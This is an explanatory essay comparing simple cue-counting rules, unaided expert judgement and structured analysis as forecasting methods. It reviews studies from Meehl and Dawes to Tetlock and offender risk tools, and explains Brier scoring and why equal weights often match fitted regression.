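# Counting Cues or Analysing in Depth: Which Forecasts AI Capabilities and Risks More Accurately?

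## What are cue-counting and structured analysis, and how is their accuracy compared?

Forecasting means saying what will happen, or how probable it is, before anyone can know the outcome. Doctors do it when they estimate how long a patient will live, and parole boards do it when they consider releasing a prisoner. A growing number of researchers forecast how soon an AI system will be able to do a certain task, or whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

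Forecasters reach their answers in three broad ways. In cue-counting, or tallying, the forecaster adds up cues by a rule set before looking at the case. A cue is an observable feature of the case, such as an applicant's test score, that helps predict the outcome. In unaided judgement, the forecaster makes an overall estimate without a formula or prescribed procedure. In structured analysis, the forecaster also uses judgement but follows prescribed steps, such as splitting a question into parts and estimating each one, or comparing rival explanations against the same evidence, as intelligence analysts do in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

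Since the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on the subject in 1954, many studies have compared formulas with unaided judgement, and the formulas have usually been more accurate. But the people they outperformed mostly worked without any method, so these studies leave open whether counting cues is more accurate than structured analysis.

### Three methods on one question

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes two hypothetical applicants to graduate school. One, here called Ana, has an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3. The other, here called Ben, has a score of 680 and an average of 3.7. The task is to predict which of them will do better.

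A rule that adds up cues has the general form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is the value of a cue and each w is the weight on it. Test scores run in the hundreds and grades from 3 to 4, so a raw sum would ignore the grades almost entirely. The usual remedy is to express each cue as a distance from the average, in standard deviations. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 60, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ana then gets +1.67 for her test and −1.00 for her grades, and Ben gets +0.50 and +1.00. In the equal-weight form every w is 1, and Ben wins by 1.50 to 0.67. Double the weight on the test and Ana wins by 2.33 to 2.00.

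The weights can matter, and there are several ways to set them. A statistician can fit them by choosing the weights that would have best predicted past students' outcomes. Someone can also preset them by hunch or make them all equal. Only preset and equal weights count as cue-counting here, though many studies group them with fitted weights as "statistical" prediction.

A still cruder tally ignores the size of the differences. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) tested a version in which each cue counts for one option or neither, the option with more cues in its favour wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Ana has the better test score and Ben the better grades, so they tie and the choice between them is random.

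"Take-the-best" chooses between two options using the first cue that separates them, without adding cues up. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, built it for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person recognises only one of the cities, she picks that one. If she recognises both, she looks up her most trustworthy cue, perhaps whether the city has a football club in the top division. If only one city has a club, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she moves to the next cue, and she guesses if she runs out. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2008) measure a cue's trustworthiness, or validity, as R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers from following the cue in the pairs it separates. If the city with the club is larger in 80 of 100 such pairs, the validity is 0.8.

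If letters of recommendation are the best cue, followed by the test and then grades, and the two applicants have equally warm letters, take-the-best moves on to the test. Ana scored higher, so the rule picks her without using the grades.

With unaided judgement, by contrast, a professor reads both files, finds Ana's essay sharper and picks Ana. She may well be right, but nobody can repeat her steps, and she might pick Ben if she reread the files later that day.

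A committee using structured analysis could split "do well" into three stages: passing the exams, finishing the degree if they pass, and publishing something good if they finish. It might give Ana 95, 70 and 60 per cent for the three stages and Ben 95, 90 and 50. Multiplying these gives about 40 per cent for Ana and 43 for Ben. The committee could also make each member write down reasons against the favourite before anyone decides. Every number is still a personal judgement, but the procedure fixes which numbers the committee has to produce and how it combines them.

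### Choosing cues and combining them are separate jobs

A tally still requires human judgment, because somebody has to decide that test scores and grades, for example, are worth counting and that higher is better. Dawes thought people do this part well. His most striking example is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with survival time. The features the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression model combined them, so the doctors had identified useful information that their overall ratings failed to capture.

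Choosing cues can itself require demanding analysis. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes experts who nominated three early-warning signs for a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040. The experts had to look for signs that correlate strongly with the outcome and only weakly with each other. Weak correlation between cues matters for any tally, because including two cues that always move together counts the same fact twice.

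Psychologists who estimate which offenders will commit another crime have separated the two jobs more carefully than researchers in any other field. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) sorts their methods by where the items come from and how they are turned into a prediction.

| Approach | Source of the items | How the items become a verdict | Example |
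|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with items from data | Statistics on past offenders | Formula | Static-99 |
| Rule with items from theory | Ideas about why people reoffend | Formula | Added-up SVR-20 |
| Structured professional judgement | Ideas about why people reoffend | Evaluator's overall rating | SVR-20 as designed |
| Unaided judgement | Whatever the evaluator notices | Evaluator's overall rating | Ordinary clinical opinion |

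The SVR-20, a checklist for the risk of sexual violence, is used for both structured analysis and cue-counting. Its designers meant evaluators to rate the items and then form their own view, but researchers often skip the second step and add up the ratings instead. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* lists the steps of the full structured procedure: identifying the risk factors, gathering information, weighing how relevant each factor is to the person, formulating an account of the risk, planning how to manage it, and reporting a summary judgement.

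A rule can also be complex. One of the offender risk-assessment tools that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon describe combines several classification trees, and its developers conceded that no clinician could memorise it. It is still a rule, because the term refers to how a tool combines cues, regardless of how much work went into building it.

### Where trend lines fit, and why "inside" and "outside" do not help

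Trend extrapolation means forecasting that a quantity will keep changing at its measured past rate. If a quantity has doubled every year for five years, the forecast for next year is double this year's figure. This is in effect a rule with one cue, the past growth rate. People can disagree at length about which series to use, but once they have chosen the series and the starting date, they use no other information about the case, and two people with the same data get the same answer.

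Many writers on forecasting would call a trend line an "outside view". The idea goes back to work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* contrasts the outside view with an "inside view", using the example of a team writing a school curriculum. To predict when the team will finish, a forecaster can study the curriculum and its writers (the inside view) or look up how long earlier teams took (the outside view). The earlier teams are a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An outcome's base rate is how often it has occurred in that class.

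The terms "outside view" and "inside view" have since taken on many other meanings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lists how people in his circle used each term. The "outside view" list includes reference classes, but also trend extrapolation, deference to surveys and the feeling that a claim sounds too weird. The "inside view" list includes detailed causal models, but also intuition after imagining a scenario, deference to a few trusted people, and trend extrapolation when supported by an argument for that particular trend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines is on both lists. Kokotajlo guessed that only a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

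The labels "outside view" and "inside view" don't indicate how deep an analysis is. Assembling four reference classes with proper data for an outside view takes weeks, and an inside view can be a ten-second hunch. Naming the method is more informative than using either label.

### Keeping score

To compare methods on probabilities, researchers mostly use the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and a paper by Glenn Brier, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

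Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives rain 80 per cent on three days, and it rains on two of them. The wet days cost (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each, the dry day costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.24. That is a poor return for three confident forecasts. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, someone who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure. Some publications still use it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.)

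The score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, provides examples of real scores. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) led the test with a score of 0.086, and the best AI models scored 0.103. A forecaster who always gave about a 71 per cent probability to what actually happened would score 0.086, and one who always gave about 68 per cent would score 0.103.

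A good Brier score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on four in five of the days given an 80 per cent chance of rain. A good score also depends on resolution, the ability to tell the wetter days from the drier ones. In a place where it rains on 80 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "80 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16, but the forecasts are nearly useless because they have no resolution. *Brier score composition* (Van Gelder, 2015) illustrates both concepts with a small set of forecasts that interest rates would not change. For late 2014, the forecaster gave "no change" at least 70 per cent, and rates held. For February to May 2015, the forecaster gave it between 60 and 70 per cent, and rates moved twice. The forecaster showed resolution by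 sensing that a change was becoming more likely, but did not lower the probabilities far enough to be well calibrated.

The rain example also shows why a method should be judged by how much it improves on a naive baseline, since a low score alone proves little. A forecast that always repeats a base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is very small for rare events. In the studies that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon collected, 12.4 per cent of the men committed another recorded sexual offence. Assigning every man a probability of 12.4 per cent, without reading any files, would have scored 0.11. For quantities that change over time, the equivalent baseline is "no change", which repeats the latest value.

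A method also has to be tested on new cases. A fitted formula partly reflects chance patterns in the data it came from, so its success on those data overstates its accuracy. Şimşek and Buckmann therefore trained their rules on half the objects in each data set and tested them on the other half. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon included only studies that tested the tool on a new sample. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes a published model for sales of high-technology products that had been tested on only six new observations. When other researchers tested it on 55, they found no evidence that it beat a much simpler extrapolation.

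### Which pairs have researchers compared?

With three methods there are three possible contests, and the evidence is very unevenly spread among them.

The most studied comparison is between rules and unaided judgement, and research on it continues. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgements about offenders. Summed scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did.

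A fair number of studies compare structured analysis with less structured practice, but they are spread across many techniques. Armstrong and colleagues counted 21 comparisons for decomposition and only five for structured analogies, a method in which experts rate how similar past cases are to the present one. They had no experimental comparison specifically for their guideline to avoid unaided judgement.

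Most of the evidence comparing rules with structured analysis, the comparison that matters most here, comes from offender assessment. These studies rarely report Brier scores, because evaluators using structured analysis tend to rate risk as "low", "moderate" or "high" instead of giving a probability. Researchers instead measure how well the ratings rank offenders by risk. One measure, d, is the difference between the average ratings of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, in standard deviations. The other, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender was rated higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both measures would be the same even if every probability were double what it should be.

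Averaged across different studies, rules appear much more accurate than judgement. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that formulas built to predict violent reoffending had a d of 0.85, compared with about 0.3 for both structured and unaided judgement. But the studies of each method involved different prisoners, countries and evaluators. In five studies where both methods used the same items on the same people, rules had no clear advantage. The d was 0.93 for the evaluators' structured judgement and 0.82 for simply adding up the items, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 375 offenders. In the two studies where addition was more accurate, the evaluators were students with little experience.

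Results from larger collections of studies are consistent with the direct comparison. Guy (2008), in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, found neither approach clearly more accurate in 44 samples that tested both. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings*, found AUCs of 0.698 for the total score and 0.701 for the evaluator's final rating in 69 samples. The final rating still carried some information that the total lacked, so the evaluators were doing more than adding up item scores. The absolute level of all such figures deserves some scepticism, because studies by a tool's own designers report roughly twice the predictive validity of independent ones, according to a finding cited in Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal*.

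A tie between a checklist and the sum of its items is also a narrow result. Both methods use the same items, which researchers had already chosen carefully, so the comparison tests only how the items are combined. It does not compare a tally with decomposition, rival hypotheses or an explicit model. Researchers in offender assessment can draw items from thousands of earlier cases with recorded outcomes, which a forecaster of an unprecedented event does not have.

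## How often do simple formulas beat expert judgement?

Outside offender assessment, researchers have mostly compared formulas with the opinions of people who have looked over the evidence. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace such comparisons back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928.

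### From Burgess to 136 studies

Burgess had records on 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts regarded as favourable or unfavourable. This method is almost pure cue-counting. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted outcomes using unaided judgement. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally produced a prediction for every offender.

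Wittman's 1941 study had a more lopsided result. It compared psychiatrists' unaided forecasts with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The items' weights came from judgement and earlier studies, and some items were themselves impressions, such as whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent.

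In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study, college counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. They interviewed each student and had aptitude scores, school records, a personality questionnaire and an eight-page form about the student's home life and hobbies. A clerk made the competing predictions by putting the values of just two variables into a regression equation, according to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The equation was about as accurate as the counsellors for the women and more accurate for the men.

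Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about 20 studies comparing formulas with clinicians' judgement. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, if we count one study with inflated statistics as a tie.

William Grove and four colleagues later did a much larger meta-analysis, pooling the results of 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. They counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula won 64 studies (47 per cent), the experts won 8 (6 per cent), and 64 were ties. In the full version, published in 2000, the formula won 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts won 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the analysis. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate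 on average.

A tie doesn't show that the formula is more accurate, but Grove and Meehl count ties in its favour because formulas cost less to run, which may be sensible for a hospital. The ties are more impressive because the clinicians had everything the formula had and more in most of the studies, and the formula never had more information than they did. The eight studies in which the clinicians did better had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. Clinicians' training and experience made no real difference to how well they did against the formula.

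The formulas with fitted weights did best. Unweighted sums of raw scores did less well, perhaps partly because they mix different scales, as in the example of Ana and Ben. Still, the 136 studies are stronger evidence for formulas in general than for cue-counting.

### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of employees and students. In each, a formula and a group of experts had predicted the same outcome from roughly the same information. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means useless predictions and 1 means perfect ones.

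| Outcome | Samples | Formula with ideal weights | Formula on new people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The middle column of correlations is the fairer one for a forecaster, because it estimates how well a formula fitted to one group would work on another. There, the formula's advantage disappears for two of the five outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues describe the gain for job performance as more than 50 per cent, which is right for ideal weights, but the gain for new applicants is 43 per cent.

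Many of these formulas had fitted weights, but eight of the workplace comparisons used equal weights and so tested cue-counting itself. The tally was more accurate than the assessors in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17. Two pairs of these comparisons each involved the same people, so there were at most six separate groups. In many cases, the assessors had watched the candidates perform exercises and then discussed them as a group. This is more organised than a hunch, but they still combined what they knew by impression.

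Experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample, faculty ratings of 38 graduate students correlated 0.74 with later success, against 0.54 for the formula. With so few students, the difference may well be due to chance.

### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires a record of them, which forecasters often lack. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) instead fitted a formula to experts' judgements.

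Goldberg's data covered 861 psychiatric patients with a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each had filled in a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, which yields eleven scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at the scores and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. For each psychologist, he ran a regression to find the weights on the eleven scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in this step. He then used the weights to rate the patients again, and checked both sets of ratings against the diagnoses.

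For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. The margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

How can a copy be better than the original? Goldberg's answer was that people have off days. A psychologist who is tired or bored will rate the same scores differently from one week to the next, and a formula never does. But a formula also misses any subtle pattern that the psychologist sees in the scores. An equation from research on judgement puts the two effects side by side:

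r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the judge's accuracy. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's forecasts. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge uses valid information that a weighted sum cannot capture.

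For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, so their sum nearly matches the observed 0.28. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second part is zero, leaving G × Rₑ, or 0.31. The psychologists gained about 0.05 from insights that the model lacked, but lost about 0.07 by straying from their own usual weights.

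Later reviews also found that formulas beat expert judgement by a modest margin. *Research on Forecasting* (Armstrong, 1986) found that models of judges had almost always beaten the judges, by small margins, in fields from medicine to marketing. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) pooled 31 studies and argued that earlier meta-analyses had understated the models' advantage by ignoring measurement error.

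Measurement error makes every method look worse than it is. A supervisor's rating, for example, is only a rough measure of how well someone does a job. Kuncel and colleagues describe two methods that correlate 0.25 and 0.30 with an outcome measured with a reliability of 0.60. With a perfect measure, the correlations would be 0.32 and 0.39, so the gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.07. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error, replacing judges with models of those judges looked more worthwhile. But the corrected figures describe what a model could do with error-free data, so a forecaster working with ordinary data should expect less.

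### Random weights

Goldberg believed that a model of a judge distils the judge's policy and discards the noise. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by building models with no policy to distil. They kept only the direction of each cue (higher test scores are good, for instance) and drew the size of every weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes reports the average correlations with the outcome:

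| What was predicted, and by whom | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by 80 Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by 41 Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
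| Faculty ratings at Oregon, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well overall as the models of the judges. This undercuts Goldberg's explanation, because the judges' particular weights added nothing useful beyond getting the direction of each cue right. Equal weights did better than both the judges and their models in every row. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four rows with a figure for new cases. The exception was the psychiatric patients, by far the largest data set of the four.

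Many writers cite this table, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The second and third rows concern the same 90 students, and the judges were other graduate students, whom few people would call experts. The last row is an artificial task. That leaves two comparisons with professionals, and in one of them the admissions committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students because the committee kept changing its rating scale. The test is also harsh on the committee because everyone in the sample had been admitted. The figure therefore measures only how well the committee ranked the applicants it accepted, not how well it screened out weak ones.

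The psychiatric data also show how much the choice of cues matters. Equal weights on all eleven questionnaire scores gave 0.34, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Another simple formula of Goldberg's, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44. Some of its lead may be luck, because Goldberg had compared a great many formulas in earlier work on these profiles.

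An even simpler rule did well at predicting bankruptcy. Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers financial ratios for 60 firms, half of which later failed, and asked them to pick out the failures. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, while models of their judgements got 72 per cent. This seemed to contradict Goldberg's finding, but Goldberg reversed the result by rescaling some badly skewed ratios. Dawes then pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 80 per cent of the firms. Only nine officers did better. But Dawes chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, so his rule had an easier test than the officers did.

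### Experts on world events

Students and patients come in large numbers and resemble one another. Wars and elections don't, so one might expect experts to do better there.

Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For most questions, the experts gave the probabilities that a quantity such as a country's defence spending or economic growth would stay about the same, go up or go down. Tetlock compared their unaided judgement with simple rules, including some that assumed the recent rate of change would continue.

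On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gives each possible answer a probability of one third. Crude extrapolation was more accurate, and formal statistical models of the past data were more accurate still. Tetlock found no subject on which the experts clearly outperformed even the crude rules. This result extends the findings about patients and students to political and economic forecasting.

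Tetlock also asked the experts how they thought, and described two styles using names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain events with a single grand theory, while "foxes" combine ideas from different sources and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated than hedgehogs, but still did worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own speciality, where they had the most material for defending their theory.

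Being a fox is a habit of mind, and Tetlock's foxes followed no prescribed steps, so their success is weak evidence for careful analysis. When he gave experts a structured exercise, asking them to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, they raised their probabilities for so many futures that the total came to well over 100 per cent. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs.

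Two decades earlier, Armstrong's review had reached a similar conclusion about experts. It found that they were less accurate than objective methods where people expected large changes, even though forecasters had long recommended expert opinion for the long range, where conditions may change a lot. It also found that expertise beyond a minimal level was of little help in forecasting change. People are especially bad at estimating exponential growth. Armstrong asked 20 business students how thick a sheet of paper would be after 40 folds, and 13 answered less than a foot. For paper a tenth of a millimetre thick, the answer is about 110,000 kilometres.

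Armstrong found one job that experts seemed to do well, which was adjusting the output of a statistical model by hand. Economists who did this sometimes improved their short-range forecasts. He tentatively suggested that experts know about recent events that don't yet show up in the data, so they are better at estimating current conditions than at predicting how they will change.

### Was the contest fair?

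In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had information the formula didn't use, and Sarbin's counsellors had an interview as well. Defenders of expert judgement often complain that experts had to work from the same few numbers as the formula. That is true of Goldberg's psychologists, who saw eleven scores and never met a patient, but not of the research as a whole.

Another complaint is that the researchers picked poor experts. A university vice-president told Dawes that his work proved only that he had used bad judges. Dawes replied that the averages did not hide a group of excellent judges, and that anyone who believes in better experts should produce them. Only five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. In the Illinois study, none of the judges beat equal weights.

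Dawes is less convincing on whether the findings extend to other kinds of outcome. The studies mostly predicted grades, diagnoses and other short-term, numerical results that recur across many cases. He saw no reason why unaided judgement should outperform formulas over longer periods, and noted that critics had had 25 years to find a counterexample. But he conceded that researchers used short-term outcomes because most studies would otherwise be infeasible. If few long-term studies can be run, the lack of counterexamples from them is weak evidence for his view.

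The same limit affects the whole body of research. A study can enter a meta-analysis only if somebody could write down the cues, apply a formula and check the results, and formulas ought to do well under those conditions. One commenter on a forum post about Dawes's paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, complained of a "huge selection bias" and suggested claiming only that some of these models sometimes outperform experts. That is too cautious for the fields researchers have studied, but about right for one-off events with no close precedent. Tetlock's study partly closes the gap between the two, but its extrapolation rules still needed a past series to extrapolate.

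Remus and Jenicke criticised Dawes's use of correlations because a correlation ignores the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Dawes answered that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, so a method only has to rank them well. That is a good answer for admissions, but it doesn't help someone who has to state the probability of an event, because a correlation, like d and the AUC, does not measure calibration. Tetlock scored probabilities, but few of the older studies did.

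The winning formulas were not very accurate either. A dean complained to Dawes that the formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". The formula explained 16 per cent of the variance in those ratings, and the committee's judgement explained 4 per cent. Dawes thought it remarkable that anyone could predict even 16 per cent, given how much a career depends on luck, and saw no reason to assume that another method could predict the rest.

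A more important limitation for comparing cue-counting with structured analysis is that the experts who lost to formulas in these studies nearly always relied on unaided judgement. Nobody required Burgess's psychiatrists, Goldberg's psychologists or Libby's loan officers to split the question into parts, test rival explanations or write down reasons against their first impression. The assessors in the hiring studies came closest to following a procedure, but they could still combine the evidence however they liked.

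In Goldberg's data, averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. This was a bigger improvement than replacing a psychologist with a model, and it made the group as accurate as an equal weighting of all eleven scores. The sum of five well-chosen scores was still clearly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

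## Why can a crude tally match a fitted model?

A tally can beat a psychologist partly because it is more consistent. But a regression equation is just as consistent, and a statistician has fitted its weights to the data, yet equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four comparisons that Dawes reported. These comparisons are between two kinds of rule, without experts or structured analysis, and most of the explanation for the result is arithmetic.

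### Four cues and 30 cases

Take four cues, each expressed in standard deviations from the average, like Ana's and Ben's scores. They correlate 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome, and every pair of cues correlates 0.2. A footnote in Dawes's paper gives the correlation between the outcome and an equal-weight sum of k cues:

(sum of the cues' correlations with the outcome) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

Here r̄ is the average correlation between the cues. The numerator is 1.2 and the denominator, the standard deviation of the sum, is √6.4, or about 2.53. The tally therefore has a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome, compared with 0.4 for the best single cue. Adding the cues helps because they are wrong in partly different cases.

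The best possible weights for these cues are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 3 : 1, and the weighted sum correlates 0.50 with the outcome. The tally weights every cue equally, although the strongest should count five times as much as the weakest, and its correlation is only 0.03 lower.

Nobody knows the best weights, though. A statistician has to estimate them from past cases, and the estimates partly reflect chance. Shieh (2009), in *Exact Analysis of Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient in Predictive Regression Models*, sets out a formula that Browne published in 1975 for how well fitted weights will do on new cases:

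ρc² = ((N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²) / ((N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p)

N is the number of cases used for fitting, p is the number of cues, ρ is the correlation that the best weights would achieve, and ρc is the correlation to expect on new cases. With 30 cases, four cues and a ρ of 0.50, the formula gives 1.6875 / 9, or 0.1875. The square root, ρc, is 0.43, which is lower than the tally's correlation.

| Cases used for fitting | Fitted weights on new cases | Equal weights |
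|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 84 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The two methods perform equally well at 84 cases, or 21 per cue. This is close to Dawes's rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal ones. Browne's formula is an approximation, and the exact values Shieh calculated for similar settings are slightly lower, so the fitted model actually needs slightly more cases to match the tally. Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker (1979), in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, checked the formula on simulated samples, some with four cues and 30 cases, and found that estimates based on it had almost no bias.

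### The flat maximum

A forecast can use very inaccurate weights and lose little accuracy. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) starts with a single cue whose correct weight is 0.9. With that weight, the cue explains 81 per cent of the variation in the outcome. With a weight of 0.8, it still explains 80 per cent, because the loss is the square of the error, 0.1².

The same thing happens with four cues. Their best weights are 0.31, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.06. The tally in effect gives each cue 0.19, which is correct for the middle two and off by 0.125 for the others. Squaring each error gives only 0.016, and after a small adjustment for the correlation between the cues, the total loss is 0.025. The tally therefore explains 22.5 per cent of the variation, compared with 25 per cent for the best weights.

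A forecaster can move some distance from the best weights without losing much accuracy, which decision researchers call a flat maximum. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that with enough positively correlated cues, almost any set of positive weights gives nearly the same predictions. This is also why random weights work tolerably. Equal weights must do better than the average set of random ones, because averaging many random sets produces equal weights and cancels some of their errors.

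Wainer also estimated the loss more generally. If k unrelated cues have correct weights anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and a forecaster gives them all 0.5, he calculated an average loss of k/96 of the variation. This looks like an arithmetic slip. The average squared error over that range is 1/48, so the loss is twice as large, or about 4 per cent of the variation with two cues. That is still modest, but it weakens his conclusion that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, whose 1975 analysis he built on, were more cautious and did not recommend equal weights when a large sample clearly showed that the weights should differ. The worked example partly supports both positions, because the fitted weights are better beyond 84 cases, but never by more than 0.03.

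### What fitting costs

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the advantage of simple rules with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the same kind of model to many samples, bias is the gap between the average of the fitted models and the truth. Variance is how much the models differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

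A tally whose cue directions are set in advance has no variance, because its weights are the same whatever the sample. In the four-cue example, its bias reduces explained variation by 2.5 percentage points, however many cases are collected. Regression has no bias in this example, but its variance lowers explained variation by about 6 points with 30 cases, 2.5 points with 84 and 0.2 points with 1,000.

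Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days, and predictions got steadily worse as complexity increased further. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. When fitted to 30 noisy observations, a degree-2 curve made better predictions than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could reproduce the true pattern.

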